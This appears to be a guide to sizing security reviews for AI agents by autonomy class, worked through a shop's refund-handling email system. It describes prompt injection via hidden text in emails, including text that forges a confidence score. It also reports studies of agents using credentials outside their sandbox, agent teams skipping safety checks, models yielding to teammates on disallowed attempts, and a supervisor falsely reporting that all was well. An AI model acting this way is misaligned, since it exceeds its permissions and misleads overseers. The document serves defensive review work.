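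Much of the advice concerns the sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent runs. The NCSC says agents should always have one. It describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside access and a locally hosted model at the top. It has a similar scale for computing, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. The shop can't use the top network level because its system has to receive email and contact the carrier, but the shop can block every connection the system doesn't need.

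Each agent should also have its own identity, with credentials that expire as soon as practical. A separate program can add the credentials to a request so the agent never sees them. Logs should cover the sandbox as well as the agent, preferably in a form nobody can alter.

Two of the recommendations are especially easy to turn into review conditions. An organisation can run an agent only during office hours at first, then extend it to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. It should also be able to shut the agent down immediately, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its program.

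According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC wants the extra controls for higher-risk deployments, and wants organisations to keep checking whether the autonomy they have granted still suits their risk tolerance. A graded table is compatible with this advice, although the NCSC doesn't provide one.

### How other schemes set the depth

NVIDIA grades its controls by how much freedom a system has in the path it takes. A level 0 system needs only the ordinary security for connections between programs. At levels 1 and 2, designers trace the data on paper, and at level 2 they also isolate or clean the untrusted data in risky flows. At level 3, they also use taint tracing while the system runs and clean all potentially untrusted data.

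NVIDIA recommends manual approval only where designers can't remove a risky flow or clean the data well enough, and at level 3 calls it a last resort. Putting approval last makes sense, given that the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused so few dangerous commands. But NVIDIA's controls all deal with untrusted data, so a team that followed them perfectly could still release a system that confuses two customers' orders.

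GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which is unrelated to the TrustX framework with the same initials, starts with what a system can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue that a custom, in-depth assessment of every agentic system is unsustainable. They prefer to attach controls to capabilities, such as running code or making payments, instead of to tools. Many tools do the same job, and one tool can do many jobs, so rules for each tool would soon be out of date. Under this approach, systems with more capabilities get more scrutiny than low-risk ones.

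The framework has baseline controls for every system and further controls for each capability. It sorts the controls into three levels, and organisations must adopt those at the most basic level. GovTech recommends a "comply or explain" approach, so a team that leaves out a control has to give a reason. CSA's addendum on agentic AI also combines baseline controls with controls for each capability.

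For the shop, the framework would flag version C's capabilities to send official messages and make payments. Version B has neither capability, because the framework counts only what a system can do autonomously, and staff approve each of version B's replies and refunds. The shop would have to add its own test of whether that approval works.

GovTech's threshold would also exclude rare disasters along with trivial risks, because a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores only 5. A simple remedy is to keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

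Stanford's *Know Your Risks* is the closest of these schemes to a complete review plan. It has three tiers, each with its own oversight:

- Low: the owner completes a checklist and keeps reassessing the system.
- Moderate: the owner adds accuracy tests, regular monitoring, a way for users to give feedback and a route to a human.
- High: the owner adds human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

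The high tier includes medical diagnosis aids and admissions screening as well as agents that modify contracts, so advisory systems can get the deepest review. Stanford also suggests acceptance tests that a team could run in an afternoon, such as "no external emails without approval" and "no permission changes".

Each tier covers systems with "any of the following" features, so a system can match more than one tier. For example, an agent that handles only low-risk data but takes irreversible actions matches both the low and high tiers. It is safer to use the higher one.

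The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans something more detailed. It is writing "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. The proposed overlays include separate ones for language-model assistants, single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. As of its last update on 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft for assistants or agents. That update changed the project's name to match an executive order directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

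| Scheme | What sets the depth | Lightest review | Deepest review | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Path freedom, adjusted for the tools | Ordinary software security | Taint tracing and cleaning of untrusted data | Nobody |
| GovTech | Capabilities and risk scores | Baseline controls | Baseline controls plus those for each capability | Organisations that choose to adopt it |
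| CSA's addendum | Capabilities | Baseline controls | Baseline controls plus those for each capability | Nobody |
| Stanford | Data, actions and autonomy | Checklist | Human oversight, annual review and tested kill switch | People who deploy AI with the university's sensitive data |
| AWS | Authority to act and to start work | Input checks and fixed boundaries | Anomaly detection and automatic containment | Nobody |
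| NIST | Type of system | Not yet published | Not yet published | Nobody |

The agencies' guidance and the NCSC's interim advice aren't binding either. Stanford's scheme is the exception because it requires people to classify all AI before deploying it, but it applies only within the university. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it mostly sorts systems by purpose.

None of these schemes comes with a trial showing that it reduces incidents. NVIDIA draws on its experience securing real systems, and GovTech applied its framework to a real fact-checker. The framework's draft risk list cites a real example or an academic study for each risk. This is decent evidence that the risks exist, but it doesn't show how much the controls reduce them or how many days of review are justified.

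### The shop's three review plans

The shop's developers have fixed several problems from the workflow map. In all three versions, the system can look up only the sender's own orders and reply only to the sender, and data can no longer leave through pictures or carrier searches. Version B caps refunds at £2,000 a day because its staff can pay any others by hand, while version C has no cap because it has no staff to pay refunds above one.

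This makes version A advisory with low consequences, version B assistive with medium consequences and version C agentic with high consequences. The numbers of days below are illustrative, and a real review could easily take twice as long.

| Work, in reviewer-days | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, permissions and limits | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy of answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Approval software and planted errors | 0 | 2 | 0 |
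| Injection tests | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Logs and alerts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shutdown and recovery | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 12 |

For version A, the reviewer spends half a day comparing the map with the running system, then gives the system 50 old emails whose correct answers the shop knows. Five of them contain hidden instructions. At four minutes each, the emails take a little over three hours. The release would stop if more than two suggestions were wrong, or if any suggestion contained another customer's details. The owner signs off, and staff report bad suggestions from then on.

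Version B's reviewer also leaves a proposed refund unanswered overnight, changes one after approval, and checks that the screen shows hidden text. The ten-day planted-error test takes only about two days of the reviewer's time. Staff have to catch at least 47 of the 50 planted drafts to reach the shop's pass mark of about 93%. A lower score stops the release, as does any refund that goes out without approval.

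Suppose staff catch 35, as in the earlier example. The shop could treat version B as agentic, which would add about five reviewer-days for injection, shutdown and recovery tests. It chooses instead to improve the approval step and repeat the planted-error test, which takes about two days. Before seeing the draft, staff now decide whether a refund is due, and they get more time for drafts that include one. In the second test they catch 47, and the head of customer service and a security reviewer sign off. The true catch rate could still plausibly be from 84% to 98%, so the quarterly tests matter.

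Version C takes longest to review because untrusted text can lead directly to a payment. Testers make 100 injection attempts through each of its three entry points: customers' emails, the delivery notes in order records and the carrier's website. If any attempt causes a refund, the release is stopped.

Even 300 failed attacks wouldn't prove that version C is safe. The true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 1%, and at that rate an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The plan therefore includes outside testers, who may try attacks the shop's staff haven't thought of.

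The next step is the shutdown drill. With 1,000 emails spread evenly over a day, version C handles three or four in five minutes and about 42 in an hour. If every email triggered the maximum refund, a five-minute shutdown would cost the shop about £350 and an hour's delay about £4,200. An attacker could send emails much faster. The reviewer therefore asks the person on duty, without warning, to stop the system, and times how long it takes before the payment company rejects a test refund. Closing the agent's program isn't enough if refunds are already waiting in a queue. If the shutdown takes more than five minutes, version C is not released.

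To test recovery, the reviewer has the system refund a staff member's card, then tries to get the money back and records how long it takes. The last step is a month-long pilot in which Version C runs during office hours and staff confirm its refunds. A senior executive then decides whether to let it issue refunds without staff confirmation.

### Cutting the review with one change

Version C's developers can reduce the 12 days by changing the system. Either of two changes would do most of the work.

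| Work, in reviewer-days | C as designed | C with a £2,000 daily cap | C without the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, permissions and limits | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy of answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Injection tests | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Logs and alerts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown and recovery | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The cap reduces the consequences from high to medium, so the shop no longer needs outside testers or a shutdown drill at a busy time. Removing the refund tool reduces them to low, because the worst realistic error is then a misleading reply. The system is still agentic in both cases.

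These savings happen only once, while the changes take up staff time every day. If customers are due 100 refunds a day, as in the earlier example, the cap leaves staff about 33 to handle, which takes over two hours at four minutes each. Without the tool, staff handle all 100, which takes almost seven hours a day and offsets the six reviewer-days saved in about a week. If the shop makes either change, it should do so for the losses it prevents and treat the shorter review as a bonus.

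Other changes barely affect customers. If the look-up tool stops returning delivery notes, version C loses one of its three entry points and the testers can skip 100 injection attempts. Only customers who ask about those notes will notice. Stanford's advice to choose the lowest autonomy that meets the need works best at this stage, before anyone depends on a tool.

### How reviews go wrong

Someone can complete a checklist without running the tests, because the questions are about whether a control exists. For example, the shop's form might include the question "Can staff stop the system?" The developer knows there is a stop button and ticks the box, without finding out that queued refunds still go through after it is pressed.

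Real tests leave evidence outside the review form. Injection attempts appear in the mail server's records, planted drafts appear in the approval queue, and a shutdown drill leaves a gap in the agent's activity. If the form records a drill on 3 March but the agent answered emails all that day, there was no drill. Identical wording in several systems' files also suggests that tests were not run, as does a long run of perfect results. If real tests would find a problem in one system out of ten, the chance of 40 clean reviews in a row is about 1.5%. A manager can check by rerunning one test from each of a few recent reviews.

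Another problem is that teams may call their systems advisory to avoid review. The label is tempting because it saves 11 days under the shop's own plans.

Permission records are the best place to look for misclassified systems. An advisory system doesn't need an account that can send, pay or delete, so a company can list every "advisory" system in its register alongside the permissions of its accounts. Payment and email records also help because they show which account carried out each action. If the register shows that a team changed "agentic" to "advisory" a week before its review and the permissions stayed the same, someone should ask why, as the team may have wanted a shorter review. Reviewers can also give teams less reason to misclassify a system by offering them a smaller version of it, with fewer tools and a shorter review.

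The opposite failure is to review harmless systems so thoroughly that dangerous ones have to wait. Suppose a company has 240 systems like version A, 40 like version B and 20 like version C. At 1, 4 and 12 days each, they need 240 + 160 + 240 = 640 reviewer-days, which three reviewers working 220 days a year can barely finish in a year. If a manager gives every version A system four days instead of one, the total rises to 1,360 days, or just over two years of work. If reviewers take systems in order of arrival, a payment agent may then wait most of that time behind chatbots that suggest meeting rooms.

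Few teams will wait two years for a review, so the worst sign of delay is a system that was in use before sign-off. The company can find these systems by comparing each one's first log entry with its sign-off date. It should also compare waiting times across the cells of the review table. If agentic systems with high consequences wait longer than advisory ones with low consequences, reviewers should take the agentic ones first and shorten the checks on the rest.

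## When to classify again

A sign-off applies to the system that the reviewer tested, with the tools, permissions, model and approvers it had at the time. Any of these can change, and the people who change them may not know that the system's class depends on them. If a developer adds a "send" tool to an advisory system, the system immediately becomes assistive or agentic, even if the register still lists it as advisory. An organisation therefore needs a list of changes that require a new classification, and a date on which the current one expires if none of those changes has occurred.

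### Changes that reopen a class

| Change | How the organisation would notice | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| A new data source | The logs list a source that is not on the workflow map | Entry points and taint tracing |
| A new tool | The running configuration lists a tool that the review file does not | Exit points, then the class |
| Wider permissions | This month's export of the account's permissions differs from last month's | Exit points and consequences |
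| Approval switched off | The system carries out more actions than people approve | The class |
| Stored memory | A distinctive word from one session turns up in a later one | Entry and exit points |
| A new model | The logs record a different model name or version | Tests of accuracy, injection and approval |
| A vendor's update | Release notes, or different answers to a fixed set of test emails | Questions to the supplier, then the map |
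| A link to another agent | An unfamiliar account calls the system or reads its output | A joint map and a joint class |

A reviewer can start at the step shown and keep any earlier work that the change doesn't affect. ExxonMobil plans to do this with the system that advises engineers on field reports. Zheng and colleagues explain that individual workflows may gain more autonomy once ordinary software can verify their results, provided the tasks are narrow and reversible. The company would not have to reassess the system's capability each time a workflow gained autonomy.

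Approval is the easiest safeguard to lose because one setting can remove it, and experienced users of coding agents tend to choose automatic approval. Permissions can also widen without anyone changing the AI system. For example, the shop's IT staff might merge two groups of accounts, giving the order look-up tool the right to edit orders. The tool's name and description would stay the same, so a reviewer would find the change only by comparing permissions.

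Someone also has to be responsible for checking whether the system has changed. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that several of the most serious failures are organisational before they are technical, such as when a tool's behaviour drifts and no process exists to detect it. The review file should list the person responsible for each check and how often they do it.

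### New models and vendors' updates

A new model can behave very differently with the same tools. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A later model could raise that rate again.

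A new model doesn't change the system's class by itself, but it can undermine the evidence behind the review. Suppose two of the day's 1,000 drafts are harmful and version B's staff catch 94% of harmful drafts, as in their second test. About 0.12 harmful drafts a day get through. If a new model produces four harmful drafts a day, and they are so well written that staff catch only 80%, the figure rises to 0.8, nearly seven times as many, while the shop's record still lists the system as "assistive, approval tested".

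Organisations often don't choose when the model changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a provider can update a model on a schedule outside a bank's own change control, so the bank's validation may be out of date the next day. They propose an inventory that software keeps current, and an agent cannot run without a valid entry in it. The inventory records each agent's model and version, its tools, the other agents it depends on, and a hash of its standing instructions (a short code that changes if the text does). The software scans these details on a schedule and whenever someone saves a change to the configuration. It also queries the provider for the version in use.

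This would catch most changes inside the organisation, but it relies on the provider to report its own. If the provider changes a product without changing the version number, the inventory won't show it. The shop can look for such changes by running the 50 old emails from version A's review through the system every week, comparing each answer with last week's, and having someone read the ones that differ in substance. This is more useful than counting mistakes, because 50 emails are too few for a single mistake to mean much. A system that is wrong 1% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 40% of weeks.

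### Connected agents

Suppose the shop has a pricing adviser that reads suppliers' emails and recommends price changes to the sales manager. It cannot act, so it is advisory. A second system updates the website on the manager's instructions and can change any price by up to 20% without further approval. It is agentic, but it reads nothing from outside the shop, so an attacker cannot easily reach it.

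A developer sends the adviser's recommendations straight to the website agent to save the manager some copying, so the advice is now an instruction. A supplier who hides text in an email may be able to raise the price of a rival's products by 20%, even though each agent's review file is still accurate.

Connected agents therefore need a joint classification:

1. Draw all the agents on one map, with an arrow for every message, shared file or shared memory between them.
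2. Trace untrusted content across those arrows as if the agents were one system.
3. List the exit points that any agent's output can trigger, directly or through another agent.
4. Apply the usual procedure to the whole group, counting only people's approvals.

Agents working together can belong to a higher class than any of them does alone. For example, an assistive agent might prepare refunds while an advisory agent comments on them for the staff. If a developer lets the comment "looks fine" count as approval, the pair is agentic.

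A company with 20 agents has 190 possible pairs, but it only needs to examine those with a connection. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw their inventory as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to those that use its output. In their simulation of 17 agents, the failure of one agent blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. That result follows from the rule they wrote for the simulation, but the graph still shows a reviewer which agents to classify again when one changes. The graph must also include undeclared links, so the company should check which accounts read each agent's output.

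### Why teams of agents check less

Even a correct joint map won't predict how a group of agents behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

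The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

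Teams of agents usually did worse than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, which meant missing 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will do on another.

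The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. After adjusting for differences between models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, and the gap fell to 3.9 points once the analysis also accounted for those three behaviours. However, trying to fix the problem is very close to the outcome being measured. Testing and noticing alone explain only about 30% of the gap, and the link was weaker for the recommender.

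A safety lead and a safety specification both helped. The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing the work.

| Change to the team | Average gain on the sepsis task, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 |

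Only the combination worked reliably across models, and even then Opus 4.6 was about 8 points short of a single agent on the recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The study covers only Claude models and goals that conflict by design, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. A shop that connects several agents should still test them together and make one of them responsible for the final result.

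*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that larger teams brought out failures even in leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 always refused when one teammate asked for a fourth attempt that a safety rule didn't allow, but they agreed in up to 8% and 6% of runs, respectively, when other teammates supported the request. This is a problem for the national cyber agencies' suggestion that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, because agents that can see one another's votes are not independent checks. In another test, a model had to check the work of sixteen teammates for misconduct. Argon wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs, while Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. Replacing the model that supervises the others is therefore a good reason to test the whole team again.

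### The case against fixed tiers

Some changes happen without any event that a log could record. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed risk tiers and levels of autonomy are insufficient on their own because systems move, sometimes gradually, along at least three dimensions:

- decision authority: whether a person or the system really decides
- process autonomy: how far the system works without human intervention
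- accountability: who answers for the result

A diagnostic tool may start as advice and gain authority as clinicians stop overriding it, even though its software hasn't changed. Accountability arrangements are still based on a doctor making the decision. Engin and Hand say that credit-scoring tools labelled "decision support" have gained authority in the same way. They recommend that organisations measure each dimension continuously and set thresholds that trigger more oversight. For example, a hospital could track how often clinicians override the tool. One threshold is the point when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

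They would keep categories, and compare them to the cut-offs doctors set on body mass index, a continuous measure, at 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". The tiers in the EU's AI Act could similarly set minimum requirements, with measurements used to adjust oversight within each tier. They also warn that changing the categories too often would confuse everyone.

They are right about gradual drift. Version B's catch rate could fall from 94% to 70% over a year even if no one touched the system and none of the changes in the table occurred. But their remedy needs reliable measures of authority, autonomy and accountability, which they acknowledge still require extensive research, and a company that has to decide this month whether an agent may issue refunds can't wait for that research.

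Three classes remain usable if each classification has triggers for reviewing it after sudden changes and an expiry date that forces someone to look for slow ones. Zeltser builds both into the Security Autonomy Matrix, where each row records the agent's autonomy, the accountable person, when a person can intervene, the remaining risk, and what reopens the decision, including the row's expiry date. Security teams already grant policy exceptions this way.

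Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. At first, a person must approve each removal, and the agent gets more autonomy if its record supports that. It could lose that autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model also reopens the decision, because the agent's record comes from the old model. If the agent's permission has an expiry date, the team that wants to keep it has to justify renewing it, whereas an open-ended permission lasts until somebody objects.

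Expiry dates also take up reviewers' time. If a company with 300 systems renewed each one every quarter, it would have 1,200 renewals a year. At half a day each, they would take 600 reviewer-days, which is nearly a full year's work for three reviewers. With the mix of systems described earlier, the company could renew the 20 most serious every quarter, the next 40 twice a year and the other 240 once a year, for a total of 400 renewals and 200 reviewer-days. Stanford reviews high-risk systems annually and also requires people to update a classification whenever a system's capabilities change.

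The organisation must also decide what happens when a permission expires. If version C went back to human approval, nobody would be available to review its 1,000 daily emails, so the shop should schedule the renewal a few weeks before the deadline.

### A worked case: sending automatically above 95% confidence

Suppose version B's developers add a setting that sends a reply automatically when the model's confidence is above 95%. It needs no new tool, model or permission, so it looks like a small change. The shop can notice it by comparing the number of replies sent with the number staff approved. If staff approved all 1,000 replies sent yesterday but only 400 of the 1,000 sent today, the system sent 600 without approval.

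The 600 replies that nobody approved make the system agentic. Refunds are still supposed to wait for staff. The reviewer checks this with a test refund that scores 99%. If it waits, refunds remain assistive.

The reviewer then returns to the workflow map to see where the score comes from. The model produces it after reading the customer's email, so the score is tainted. An attacker could hide a sentence in the email telling the model to report 99% confidence, and the same email would then control both the reply and the decision to skip the check. Even without an attacker, the score may be unreliable, because a model that reports 95% confidence isn't necessarily right 95% of the time.

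Before the change, staff missed about 0.12 harmful drafts a day, out of two. If harmful drafts are equally common above and below the threshold, 1.2 a day now go out unread, and staff miss about another 0.05 among the 400 drafts they still check. The total number of harmful drafts sent out is therefore about ten times what it was.

The score may be better than that at picking out safe replies, and staff now have 144 seconds per draft instead of 57.6. But even if they used the extra time to catch every harmful draft they saw, the shop would be worse off unless fewer than one in 5,000 automatic replies was harmful. To show that with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 15,000 replies above the threshold and find no harmful ones. That is 25 days of email, and checking it would take 500 hours at two minutes per reply. A new model would produce its own scores, so the shop would have to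 repeat the check.

The consequences of a bad reply are low, since the system can write only to the sender and look up only the sender's orders. The refunds keep their medium score. The reviewer therefore adds the tests for a low-consequence agentic system to those version B has already passed:

| Extra work | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|
| Updating the map | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of automatic replies | 0.5 |
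| Injection tests, including attempts to raise the score | 1.5 |
| Logs and alerts | 1 |
| Shutdown and recovery | 1 |
| Repeating the planted-error test on the new queue | 2 |
| Total | 6.5 |

This is more than the four days that version B's original review took. The shop chooses a narrower setting instead. About 50 emails a day are only about opening hours. When the model puts an email in that category, ordinary software sends a fixed text that the managers wrote. The system is still agentic, but a planted instruction can at most make it send a customer the opening hours. The permission lasts 90 days, or less if the model is replaced. If nobody renews it, those emails go back to the staff's queue.
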